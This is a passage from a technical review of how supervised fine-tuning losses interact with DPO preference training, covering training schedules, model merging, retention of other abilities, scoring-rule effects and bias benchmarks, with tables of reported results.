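| In sequence | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Summed | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |

The worst summed or alternating run beat the best sequential run by 16 points on win rate. On MMLU, the differences from the matching sequential run range from −0.8 to +2.8 points, and three of the nine are negative. ALRIGHT's MMLU score falls by 2 points and then rises by almost 3 as the weight moves towards DPO, which looks more like variation between runs than a trade-off. The comparison also lacks a score for Llama before training, so it can't show whether any schedule lost knowledge. **The results support better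 preference learning, as measured by the win rate, much more firmly than better retention.**

Another possible explanation for the win rate is that the GPT-4 judge rewards models that kept more of the supervised style. GPT-4 wrote the supervised answers, while many of the chosen answers in HH-RLHF are weak. Asked what goes in a tackle box, a sequentially trained model began, "Lures for fish. And stuff," while the other models listed equipment in full sentences. A result on the smaller Pythia-1B is consistent with this explanation, since the sequential model reached a lower DPO loss than the jointly trained ones when DPO came last.

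The sequential runs were also at a disadvantage because, unlike the joint runs, they had no rule for stopping once both losses were good enough. A better-tuned sequence might do considerably better. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, for example, cut the learning rate of Llama-3's supervised stage from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ and got better results after the same DPO stage.

### The cost of summing

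Summing the losses increased runtime by up to 58% and GPU use by up to 7% on Llama-3-8B, compared with sequential training. On Pythia-1B, the increases were up to 53% and 37%. Fernando and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in GPU use on Llama to gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT need only slightly more computing resources than sequential training, apart from MAXRIGHT's preliminary runs.

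This overhead arises because the supervised examples are separate from the preference pairs. If the supervised term trains the model on the chosen answer from the same pair, as in the loss Pang's group used, it adds almost no overhead because DPO has already computed that answer's log-probability. Alternating therefore saves resources mainly when the supervised term uses replay data or other separate text.

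### When the order matters

On Pythia-1B, sequential training tended to favor whichever loss came last. Even with five passes of DPO and only one supervised pass, the model ended up biased towards the supervised objective.

One proposed reason is that supervised training moves the weights further. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that supervised training changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did in every layer, and suggests that a later supervised stage overwrites what reinforcement learning taught. *SRFT* (2025) also found that supervised training works better before reinforcement learning than after it. In a preliminary experiment, summing the two losses was more efficient than supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Both papers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason,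 so they are only indirect evidence about DPO.

Running DPO after supervised training can reverse some of the capability loss. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) fine-tuned seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and tracked changes across 28 benchmarks. In a controlled comparison, supervised training lowered scores by an average of 12.7% relative to the original model, while DPO on matched data lowered them by 2.7%. Supervised training on legal data cut the Llama models' instruction-following score by 13.5%, but the loss shrank to 1.7% when DPO followed. In these experiments, the supervised stage caused most of the loss, and adding DPO afterward did not increase it overall.

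Sometimes the schedule hardly matters. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to recognise paraphrases. Accuracy was 89.9% with supervised training alone, 89.5% with DPO alone, 89.8% when DPO followed a short supervised stage, and 90.1% when it followed a long one. The preference pairs carried nearly the same information as the supervised labels, so there was little conflict between the two losses.

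### Merging separately trained models

A developer can train on each objective separately and then combine the results. In *PAFT*, Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two sets of added weights (LoRA) on the same pretrained model, one with the supervised loss on UltraChat conversations and one with DPO on UltraFeedback. They then merged both sets into the pretrained model.

Merging can fail when many small, unimportant changes in one model blur an important change in the other. Most of DPO's changes were already close to zero, but those from supervised training were not. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the supervised loss:

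$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \mu \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{pre}} \rVert_1$$

The last term is the sum of the absolute weight changes, and $\mu$ sets its strength. With this penalty, more than 90% of the changes were nearly zero. The table gives the average accuracy on six tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. Task arithmetic adds the two sets of changes. TIES keeps the largest changes, discards those whose sign conflicts with the majority, and combines the rest.

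| Training | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| Sparse supervised, then DPO | 63.9 | 58.9 |
| Merged by TIES | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| Merged by TIES, sparse supervised | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Merged by task arithmetic, sparse supervised | 64.9 | 66.3 |

Pentyala and colleagues tested five merging methods. When the weight changes from supervised training were sparse, all five beat training in sequence, in either order, on both models. Sparsity was essential for TIES but made little difference to task arithmetic, and a plain weighted average did slightly better without it.

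Much of the large margin on Llama comes from a poor sequential run. DPO after supervised training lowered Llama's score by almost 4 points but raised Mistral's by 3. On Mistral, DPO alone reached 63.3, and more than four fifths of the merged model's gain over that score came from TruthfulQA. The merged model scored slightly lower than DPO alone on MMLU and GSM8K. Merging made the model better at avoiding misconceptions, but it didn't repair any loss of knowledge or mathematical ability, because DPO hadn't caused one.

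### Merging during training

Merging once at the end creates a compromise between two finished models. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, found that averaging a DPO model with its supervised starting point often restored abilities but gave up some of the preference gains. They moved the merging into each training step:

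$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta_t) + \alpha\,F(\theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

Here $\Delta\theta_t$ is the ordinary DPO update, and $\theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the whole change that supervised training made to the pretrained model. In the version called OnDARE, $F$ keeps a random subset of the entries and sets the rest to zero. The weight $\alpha$ is tiny, with a best value of $5\times10^{-7}$ in one test. The rule keeps pushing the model a little further in the direction that supervised training took, rather than pulling it back to its supervised weights.

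| Model | Test average before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with OnDARE | AlpacaEval 2.0 after DPO | With OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 59.3 | 24.1 | 25.7 |

OnDARE improved both measures on all three models, although the AlpacaEval gain on the smallest was only 0.05 points. On Qwen1.5-7B, merging once at the end lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.4 to 1.7 points. But plain DPO had not lowered the test average on any of the models, so OnDARE had no average loss to prevent. On Llama, the whole net gain came from two of the seven categories, agent tasks and code-switching (mixing languages in an answer), while the coding score fell by 1.3 points.

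The method's protective effect was clearer when Lu and colleagues made DPO's beta very small. At a beta of 0.001, ordinary training reduced Qwen1.5-7B's score on MT-Bench, a chat test, from 6.97 before DPO to 6.25. With OnTIES, a related version of the method, the score stayed above 6.9. The method needs extra memory to hold a set of weight changes as large as the model itself.

### Later evidence on merging

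Results on model merging since 2024 are mixed. Thede and colleagues merged fine-tuned models with their originals and found that the more of the original they kept, the less the model forgot and the less it gained on legal tasks. Harmon and colleagues were surprised that merging two checkpoints did not reduce forgetting in their experiments. By contrast, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged pretrained and instruction-tuned models and recovered calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, without losing accuracy.

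*The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) is the closest test of merging a supervised model with one trained by reinforcement learning. It tried three merging methods at several ratios, using models that reason about images. The most promising mixture kept each original model's strength on one benchmark but did less well on the others.

PAFT's observation that supervised changes are harder to merge has held up better. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) used TIES to merge models trained on different tasks. Performance fell by 19% on average for supervised models and by 7.1% for models trained with reinforcement learning. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar contrast in GPT-2 Medium. Merging a helpfulness model with a harmlessness model lowered each task's score by about 0.03 when both were trained with DPO, and by over 0.10 when both were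 trained with supervised learning.

Merging also makes it easier to add abilities later. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) compared merging with joint reinforcement learning on three rewards in a 32-billion-parameter model. Joint training failed to balance the three abilities, and the developers would have had to search for a new balance each time they added another. With merging, they could train one new expert and adjust only the merging weights.

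That study balanced several rewards, which is a different problem from balancing a supervised loss against DPO. Neither 2024 comparison settles the question, because Fernando's group did not test merging and Pentyala's group did not test a summed loss.

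## Does the combination preserve ability on other tasks?

Showing that a supervised term preserves an ability requires running the same preference training with and without the term, then testing both models on tasks the training did not cover. Few published experiments do both. The best-known comparison includes both runs but tests only the training task, and the most careful measurement of other tasks lacks a matching run.

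### A large gain on the training task

The clearest evidence for the supervised term comes from Pang and colleagues (2024), who trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems and compared the combined loss with several alternatives. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set after one round of training.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
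| Supervised, on human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| Supervised, on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| Supervised on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO plus supervised term, $\lambda = 1$ | 73.1 |
| Supervised on the chosen solutions, then DPO plus supervised term | 73.1 |

Adding the supervised term to DPO raised the score by 11.3 points. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of this difference is about 1.8 points, so the gain is too large to come from the choice of test problems. Pang's group reports only one run of each method. It also picked lambda from four values, which gives the combined loss a slight advantage.

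Supervised training before DPO did not replace the supervised term in the loss. Training on the chosen solutions reached 65.2%, and running DPO afterward lowered this to 60.3%. When the loss included the term, the earlier supervised stage made no difference.

These scores fit the log-probability curves described earlier, in which the chosen solutions became less likely under DPO alone and more likely with the supervised term. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell most steeply in the run that began with supervised training, which also had the lowest accuracy of all the trained models. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened in every run, so a widening gap did not indicate which model would solve more problems.

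These results measure only how well the model learned the task it was trained on. The training and test problems came from the same dataset, and the comparison includes no unrelated task, so a model could gain 17 points in school mathematics and get worse at other tasks without the comparison showing it. Pang's group also repeated the procedure for three more rounds, which raised accuracy to 81.6%. Each round used the previous round's model as the reference model, so by the end nothing in the loss tied the model to the original Llama.

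Liu and colleagues came closer to testing retention. They trained a Gemma model with about 7 billion parameters on general preference data, using either plain DPO or DPO plus a supervised term with a lambda of 0.2. They report that the combined loss did as well as DPO or better on mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and short Python programs (MBPP). This is mild evidence for the supervised term, because the runs used a single random seed and a comparison with DPO doesn't show whether the model kept everything it could do before preference training.

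### Three tasks, three outcomes

Yuan measured retention much more thoroughly in November 2026. Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a lambda of 0.5, kept its accuracy at extracting fields from company filings, lost a few points at writing tool calls in JSON, and lost about 30 points at routing queries to one of five labels.

Yuan set the equivalence bound, the scoring rules and how to interpret each possible outcome before seeing six of the eight runs. The other two runs were repeats of pilot runs. In the six new runs alone, the changes were −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50 points, and all three verdicts stayed the same.

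The preference data contained 647 pairs. In 447 of them, the chosen answer was a long analysis and the rejected answer was a shortened copy without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 200, the chosen answer was a correct tool call and the rejected one named the wrong tool. No pair involved routing or extraction.

A weak supervised term probably doesn't explain why the routing task was not protected. Yuan's loss averages both parts over tokens, so their pushes on the chosen answer are easy to compare. The preference push is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and it starts at 0.25 with the study's beta of 0.5. The supervised push has a constant weight of 0.5, so it was twice as strong as the preference push at the first step and about 21 times as strong at a margin of 3. In Pang's experiments, the supervised push was about a tenth as strong as the preference push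 at the first step.

The term also kept the chosen answers from becoming much less likely. At the end of training, their log-probability was on average within about 0.05 nats per token of its starting value, while that of the rejected answers had fallen by 14.2 nats per token. More than 96% of the margin came from suppressing rejected answers. The size of the drop for rejected answers depends on numerical precision. Yuan trained with the base model compressed to 4 bits per weight. When the same trained adapters ran on the uncompressed model, the rejected answers' log-probability had fallen by only 5.9 nats per token, while that of the chosen answers had again barely changed.

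The probability of correct answers to the test questions changed. The next table gives the change on the uncompressed model, with the factor by which a typical token's probability changed.

| Task | Change in log-probability of correct answer (nats per token) | Factor per token | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −0.15 | 0.86 | −0.55 |
| JSON tool call | −1.04 | 0.35 | −3.52 |
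| Routing | −1.47 | 0.23 | −30.16 |

Holding the training answers in place did not hold these in place.

The table also shows that probability can fall without accuracy falling. The model always wrote its most likely token, so a correct token could lose much of its probability and still be written, as long as no other token became more likely. The format and the list of tools dictate most of a JSON tool call, which leaves few plausible alternatives to the correct token, but a routing label has no similar constraints. Of the 45 tool-call errors that training introduced across the eight runs, 35 were wrong stock symbols, the one part the model had to fill in freely.

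The routing failures changed in kind during training.

| Stage | Average margin | Correct (%) | Invalid label (%) | Valid but wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 0.75 | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| Margin first reaches 1 | 1.09 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| Margin first reaches 3 | 3.12 | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| Margin first reaches 5 | 5.13 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| Step 180 (end) | 6.73 | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 |

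Accuracy before training was 93.8%, so more than a quarter of the eventual loss had occurred by step 20. Yuan used a constant learning rate with no warm-up, and the abrupt start may account for some of that early loss. The model invented invalid labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", in the same capitalised style as the real ones. It did not write long prose like the chosen answers, so simple over-imitation of the supervised targets doesn't explain the failures. The later recovery came entirely from fewer invalid labels, while wrong choices among the valid ones kept increasing.

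Final routing accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across the eight runs, so a study with only one run could have reported a loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45.

It is unclear why routing suffered most. Yuan points out that a bare label is the format least like the long answers that dominate the preference data. But the preference data had no extraction examples either, and extraction ability was preserved. At least half of the extraction questions concerned a company and filing section that also appeared in the preference data, so familiarity may have helped. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

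The study has no matching run at a lambda of 0, which would remove the supervised term. Judging by the spread between its existing runs, eight such runs would be enough to detect an effect of about 12 points on routing and 2 to 3 points on tool calls. A third set with the supervised loss alone would help show which of the two losses caused the damage. Without these runs, the study shows only that a strong supervised term does not guarantee retention.

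### Apparent losses and the scoring rule

An exact-match scoring rule nearly led Yuan to report a second collapse. In a pilot run, extraction accuracy at a margin of 3 appeared to fall from 97.5% before training to 55.0%. In 69 of the 72 failures, however, the model had written a section number as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", or made a similar change. Counting these answers as correct raised the score to 98.1%. Yuan wrote the corrected rule after the pilot and froze it before the main experiment. Over all eight runs, average accuracy at the same margin was 61.6% under exact matching and 98.8% under the corrected rule.

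The model still identified the correct section, but the change could cause errors elsewhere. A program that looks up "Item 1" in a database would have failed on more than a third of these records. By the end of training, the altered form appeared in only 9% of answers.

A scoring rule can even reverse the direction of a result. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K. The strict rule accepts an answer only in the required format, while the lenient rule extracts the number wherever it appears. These are the scores of the model with 3 billion parameters:

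| Training | Strict score (%) | Lenient score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| Supervised | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |

Both kinds of training raised the model's score under the strict rule but lowered it by about 20 points under the lenient rule. These are single runs, but test-set noise is unlikely to explain differences that large. Any claim that a loss function preserves or damages an ability should therefore include scores under both kinds of rule.

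### When the supervised loss does most of the work

A combined loss can beat DPO even if the preference part contributes very little. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, included the comparison needed to check this. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models to fill gaps in code without using methods, variables or imports that don't exist. The chosen answer was the code a developer had written, and the rejected answer was a plausible but wrong version from a stronger model.

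The researchers trained on the same set of about 100,000 pairs in three ways, using the supervised loss on the chosen answers, DPO, or ORPO. ORPO combines the two kinds of loss and, in its original form, gives the supervised loss much more weight. The scores are the percentage of gaps filled exactly as the developer had filled them. Delulu tests for invented names, which the training targeted, while the other tests cover code completion more generally.

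| Test | Model size | Before | Supervised | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delulu | 7B | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |
| HumanEval-Infilling, single line | 7B | 40.2 | 57.3 | 8.5 | 56.7 |
| SAFIM, calls to libraries | 7B | 53.9 | 72.6 | 38.1 | 71.0 |
| SAFIM, control flow | 7B | 4.8 | 39.2 | 8.9 | 41.0 |
| Delulu | 3B | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
| HumanEval-Infilling, single line | 3B | 52.4 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 54.9 |
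| HumanEval-Infilling, multiple lines | 3B | 27.1 | 11.0 | 19.5 | 9.3 |

DPO badly damaged the skill it was supposed to improve. ORPO avoided the damage, but so did the supervised loss alone. On the larger model, ORPO and the supervised loss scored within 2 points of each other on all nine tests in the study. Anyone who compared ORPO only with DPO would credit the combination with a gain that the supervised loss achieves alone.

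Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to the models writing past the end of the gap. This is plausible because both answers in a pair stop where the gap stops, and DPO learns only from their differences, so its updates to the ending largely cancel. The supervised loss trains the ending directly. Yet when the researchers cut every answer to the correct number of lines, the larger DPO model's score on Delulu rose only from 24.2% to 25.8%. Most of the errors must therefore have another cause, unless the extra text was usually on the same line as the answer.

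Likelihood displacement is a good candidate explanation because many of the pairs differed by a single name, and displacement is worst when the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly. Adding a modest supervised term to DPO would test this directly, but the study did not include that run. The ORPO results are weak evidence because ORPO also drops the reference model and changes the form of the preference loss.

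The last row of the table shows that supervised training can reduce ability. On gaps of several lines, the smaller model's score fell from 27.1% to 11.0% after supervised training and to 9.3% after ORPO. DPO did less harm. The test has only 118 items, but the supervised model's fall is about three times its standard error. Erfanian's group attributes this fall to the training answers, which were mostly one line long and taught the smaller model to keep everything short. The larger model, trained on the same answers, improved from 16.1% to 22.9%. A supervised term that imitates those chosen answers would carry the same risk.

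### Cases with little loss to prevent

Sometimes preference training reduces general ability so little that a supervised term has almost no loss to prevent. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct new facts in two stages. They first trained it on synthetic text about a set of articles, then used preference pairs to improve its recall of that text. The average score on six general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, fell by 0.063 in the first stage and 0.008 in the second (almost certainly fractions, so 6.3 and 0.8 points). In a second experiment, on facts that change over time, the preference stage lowered the score by 1.3 points.

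The other preference losses in the study, including plain DPO, caused similarly small drops, though none had a supervised term. However, Yamamoto and Kawahara mixed in general-purpose preference pairs to prevent forgetting, and these made up half of the training data. This is replay through the preference loss instead of the supervised loss. They did not measure how much it contributed.

Stable averages also hid a large loss of recently learned facts. In the second experiment, the model correctly answered 88.5% of questions about the new and old facts after the first stage, but only 73.8% after plain DPO. The drop occurred because DPO trained the model against rejected answers that were mostly correct. The model had generated these answers itself, and about 85% of them were factually correct and differed from the chosen answers only in style. Making them less likely also weakened the model's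 knowledge of the facts they contained.

Style-debiased DPO uses another language model to find such pairs, reverses their preference, and weights them so that the signal from style cancels out. Accuracy rose to 98.2%, but this result comes from a single run. Correcting the pairs removed the cause of the lower accuracy. A supervised term would have kept the chosen wording likely, but DPO would still have made correct answers in other wordings less likely.

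Lowering the learning rate also helped. On questions about long stories, the model scored 56.2% before preference training. After plain DPO, it scored 47.0% with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 54.6% with half that rate, and 56.3% with a quarter of it. The lowest rate avoided the decline without any change to the loss function, but it brought no real gain.

Li found even smaller changes in general ability. After training on GSM8K, the average score on three tests of science questions and common sense stayed within 0.3 points of its starting value for all six methods tested on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and within 0.6 points for the five tested on the 7-billion-parameter model. With plain DPO, the score changed by only −0.06 and −0.21 points, so adding a supervised term could not have shown a useful benefit here.

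Two differences between the experiments may explain why these results seem to conflict with Yuan's 30-point loss. Li's general tests ask the model to choose between given options, so they can't detect a model that invents options of its own. Both studies used LoRA (Li's only for the largest model), but Yuan's learning rate was 50 times as high, and how much ability a supervised term can preserve depends on how much damage the rest of the training does.

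### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also ran the broadest comparison of preference losses so far, with DPO and 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each loss had five runs, and the test was again GSM8K, the training task. These are the results most relevant to the supervised term, with the best and worst methods:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
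| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 51.4 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| DPO | 49.8 | | |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

If 19 methods were exactly as good as DPO, independent tests at the usual 5% level would still have a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a p-value threshold of 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by that standard. SimPO, which drops the reference model and has no supervised term, was significantly worse than DPO.

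ORPO is the only method that Li labels as including supervised training. The original CPO has a supervised term, but Li describes it only as a contrastive loss without a reference model. DPOP, presumably DPO-Positive, has no supervised loss. The comparison did not include plain DPO with an added supervised term.

Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, but the null result does not show that the supervised term has no benefit. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for ORPO's advantage is about 1 to 7 points, and the interval adjusted for 19 tests is roughly −2 to +10. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit and with a very large one. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but a 4.1-point difference did not reach the significance threshold.

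The measured variation between runs is also doubtful. Li found that a software bug had made many runs ignore their random seeds, so supposedly different runs were identical. The standard deviation of DPO's accuracy is 2.27 points in the comparison of variants, but only 0.61 in three runs after the fix. With the smaller figure, ORPO's lead would probably have passed even the corrected test.

It is unclear what ORPO's lead would show, because supervised training alone reached 54.4% on the same model, slightly above ORPO. This repeats the pattern from the code experiments in mathematics. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* separates the supervised and preference steps in methods that normally mix them, which is the right way to find out what each contributes. It reports that the exact score used in the preference loss was not the main difference between the algorithms.

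The advantage of supervised training may not extend to larger models. In Li's experiments at 7 billion parameters, supervised training raised GSM8K accuracy only from 75.8% to 76.4%, while DPO reached 83.9%. SimPO, the worst of the 20 losses on the small model, scored highest, at 85.8%. Formatting accounted for part of the reversal. Under the lenient rule, the supervised model scored 80.3% and SimPO 81.0%, while DPO led with 85.0%. Li did not test ORPO at this size.

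## Can the combination reduce social bias without losing accuracy?

Developers also use preference training to reduce social bias, a model's tendency to treat people differently because of their gender, race, age or similar traits. The chosen answer in each pair avoids a stereotype and the rejected answer relies on one. Some common bias tests give full marks to a model that never gives a definite answer, and on others a model can learn the opposite stereotype without losing points. These flaws affect any judgement of the supervised term.

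### What the tests reward

BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In one item, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "can't be determined". The last option is correct because the text doesn't include this information. Other items supply the missing fact. If the text says that the grandson was struggling with the app, for instance, the correct answer is the grandson.

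A model that always picks "can't be determined" gets every ambiguous item right and looks perfectly unbiased. It also gets every item with a clear answer wrong, but a study that uses only ambiguous items will miss this.

StereoSet compares the probabilities a model assigns to different continuations of a text. After "The physicist was getting ready to go to work", one continuation describes an older white man with glasses, another describes a young woman with perfect vision, and a third is unrelated to the context. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical continuation than to the anti-stereotypical one. The ideal score is 50, and scores of 30 and 70 show equal bias in opposite directions. The language modelling score is the percentage of items on which the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful continuation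 than to the irrelevant one. Guessing would give 50, and the ideal is 100.

In an early experiment, Allam (2024), in *BiasDPO*, used BBQ to choose between losses for training Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on just over 1,100 pairs about gender, race and religion. Accuracy on BBQ rose from 50% to 65%. Allam tried several preference losses, including SLiC, which contains a supervised loss. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which has no supervised loss, gave the best result. The only check on other abilities was TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 42% to 45%.

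### A 36-point gap with several possible causes

One comparison, in *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025), used 15,388 preference pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote step-by-step reasoning that led to the correct answer, and a model then rewrote it to reach a wrong answer through a specific shortcut, such as assuming that doctors are male. Some pairs came from BBQ and others from HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another when the two share misleadingly many words.

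The table shows results for two models. CPO is the only one of the losses that has a supervised term. BCO learns from answers marked good or bad, and C2PO is the group's own method.

| Loss | LLaMA-2-13B: BBQ accuracy (%) | BBQ bias | HANS accuracy (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: BBQ accuracy (%) | BBQ bias | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.4 | 5.6 | 57.9 | 91.2 | 8.8 | 51.2 |
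| CPO | 86.8 | 5.8 | 85.7 | 95.2 | 7.6 | 96.9 |
| IPO | 82.1 | 7.2 | 77.9 | 89.1 | 8.7 | 97.7 |
| BCO | 88.5 | 6.8 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 6.8 | 86.8 |
| C2PO | 97.5 | 3.6 | 95.9 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 99.6 |

On LLaMA, CPO was 36 points more accurate on BBQ than DPO, with almost the same bias score. The supervised term may not explain this gain, because IPO and BCO achieved most or all of it without one, and C2PO, which also lacks one, did best of all. CPO also differs from DPO by dropping the reference model. On Qwen, the BBQ gap between DPO and CPO shrank to 4 points. The gap on HANS grew to 46 points, but IPO did slightly better than CPO there.

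The supervised term was probably active in the CPO runs. Feng and colleagues include it in their formula and say they used the official implementation, but they don't give its weight. All the models also went through supervised fine-tuning before preference training, so the DPO result reflects both objectives applied in sequence rather than DPO alone.

Likelihood displacement could explain most of the results in the table, since the rejected answers were rewritten copies of the chosen ones. IPO may limit displacement without a supervised term because it trains towards a fixed gap between the two answers (5 nats at the study's setting of 0.1), whereas DPO keeps widening the gap. The paper reports no log-probabilities, so this is a guess.

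The bias score needs care too. It adds up how far the error rates for each social group $d$ differ from the overall rates:

$$\text{Bias} = \sum_d |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_d| + \sum_d |\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_d|$$

FPR and FNR are the rates of false positives and false negatives. For two groups of equal size and only one kind of error, error rates of 10% and 30% give a score of 20 points, while rates of 90% for both groups give a score of 0. The score therefore reflects unequal treatment but not frequent errors. On LLaMA, the DPO model gave a wrong or invalid answer to half the BBQ questions and the CPO model to about 13%, yet their bias scores differ by only 0.2.

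Feng's group writes that DPO lowered bias by "silencing" the model at the cost of accuracy. But the study used only ambiguous BBQ questions, on which declining to name a person is the correct answer. A more cautious model would have scored higher, unless it gave no valid answer. The paper also has no scores for the untuned LLaMA or the 14-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell whether DPO damaged LLaMA's accuracy or failed to improve it. The second is plausible because a smaller model in the same study scored 56.4% before preference training.

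Some of the numbers also look like copying errors. BCO has identical BBQ results on both models, and another method has identical BBQ results on the 14-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. On MNLI, a general test of whether one sentence follows from another, C2PO scores 98.1% in one table and 65.9% in a second, apparently for the same model.

### General knowledge and mathematics

Feng's group tested general ability only on the 7-billion-parameter model, in a comparison that left out both plain DPO and CPO. None of the losses in it has a supervised term. These are some of the results:

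| Training | BBQ accuracy (%) | BBQ bias | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 4.8 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| BiasDPO | 57.6 | 9.1 | 51.9 | 71.3 |
| BCO | 58.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 | 71.1 |
| IPO | 58.2 | 9.1 | 51.6 | 69.1 |
| IPO with C2PO added | 62.5 | 7.0 | 46.8 | 76.4 |

Preference training without a supervised term did not lower knowledge or mathematics scores in the first three trained models. It barely changed BBQ accuracy but roughly doubled the bias score, so it did not make the model fairer.

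The researchers attribute the gains in mathematics to better reasoning habits. The chosen answers put the final answer in a marked box, so format may also explain part of the gains, as in Li's GSM8K experiments.

Adding C2PO to IPO lowered MMLU by 4.8 points, about eight times the standard error from the choice of questions, but raised GSM8K. C2PO penalises a pair until the chosen answer is ahead by a set amount, which is 10 nats per token with the published settings. Training toward such a large gap could plausibly disturb unrelated knowledge, although adding C2PO to the other losses lowered MMLU by less than a point or not at all.

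### Supervised training and DPO compared directly

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised training and DPO on the same StereoSet data. Supervised training taught models to imitate the anti-stereotypical continuation, while DPO taught them to prefer it to the stereotypical one. The paper then tested the models on ambiguous BBQ questions and on FairMT-Bench, a set of five-turn conversations that can draw out biased replies. The next table shows the average percentage of bias-free answers across six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

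| Method | BBQ (%) | FairMT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 72.2 |
| Supervised training | 51.4 | 74.8 |
| DPO | 58.0 | 77.4 |
| Task vector | 71.3 | 73.7 |
| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 85.5 | 96.2 |

In each test, DPO did better than supervised training on five of the six models, all except Qwen2.5-7B. On BBQ, supervised training improved only Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.1 points, and lowered the scores of three others by 3 to 10 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO generalises better because it trains on both the good and the bad answer.

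Their BBQ score counts an anti-stereotypical answer as bias-free, even though an ambiguous question supports that answer no more than the stereotypical one. The prompt also listed only the two people, with an instruction to choose one. A model that picked at random would score 50%, close to what most of these models scored before training. A model that always picked the anti-stereotypical person would score 100%, so the measure can't detect a reversed bias.

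Neither supervised training nor DPO changed general ability much. On four of the models, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, changed by at most 0.6 points. Accuracy on COPA, a small test of cause and effect, changed by at most 2 points. The benchmark doesn't include mathematics or longer writing tasks.

Supervised training may have preserved ability partly because it had so little effect. Mistral's BBQ score changed by 0.07 points, and its scores on the three general tests did not change. The task vector method had much larger effects. It trains a copy of the model to give biased answers and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. This reduced bias on BBQ more than DPO did, but COPA accuracy fell by 13 to 34 points.

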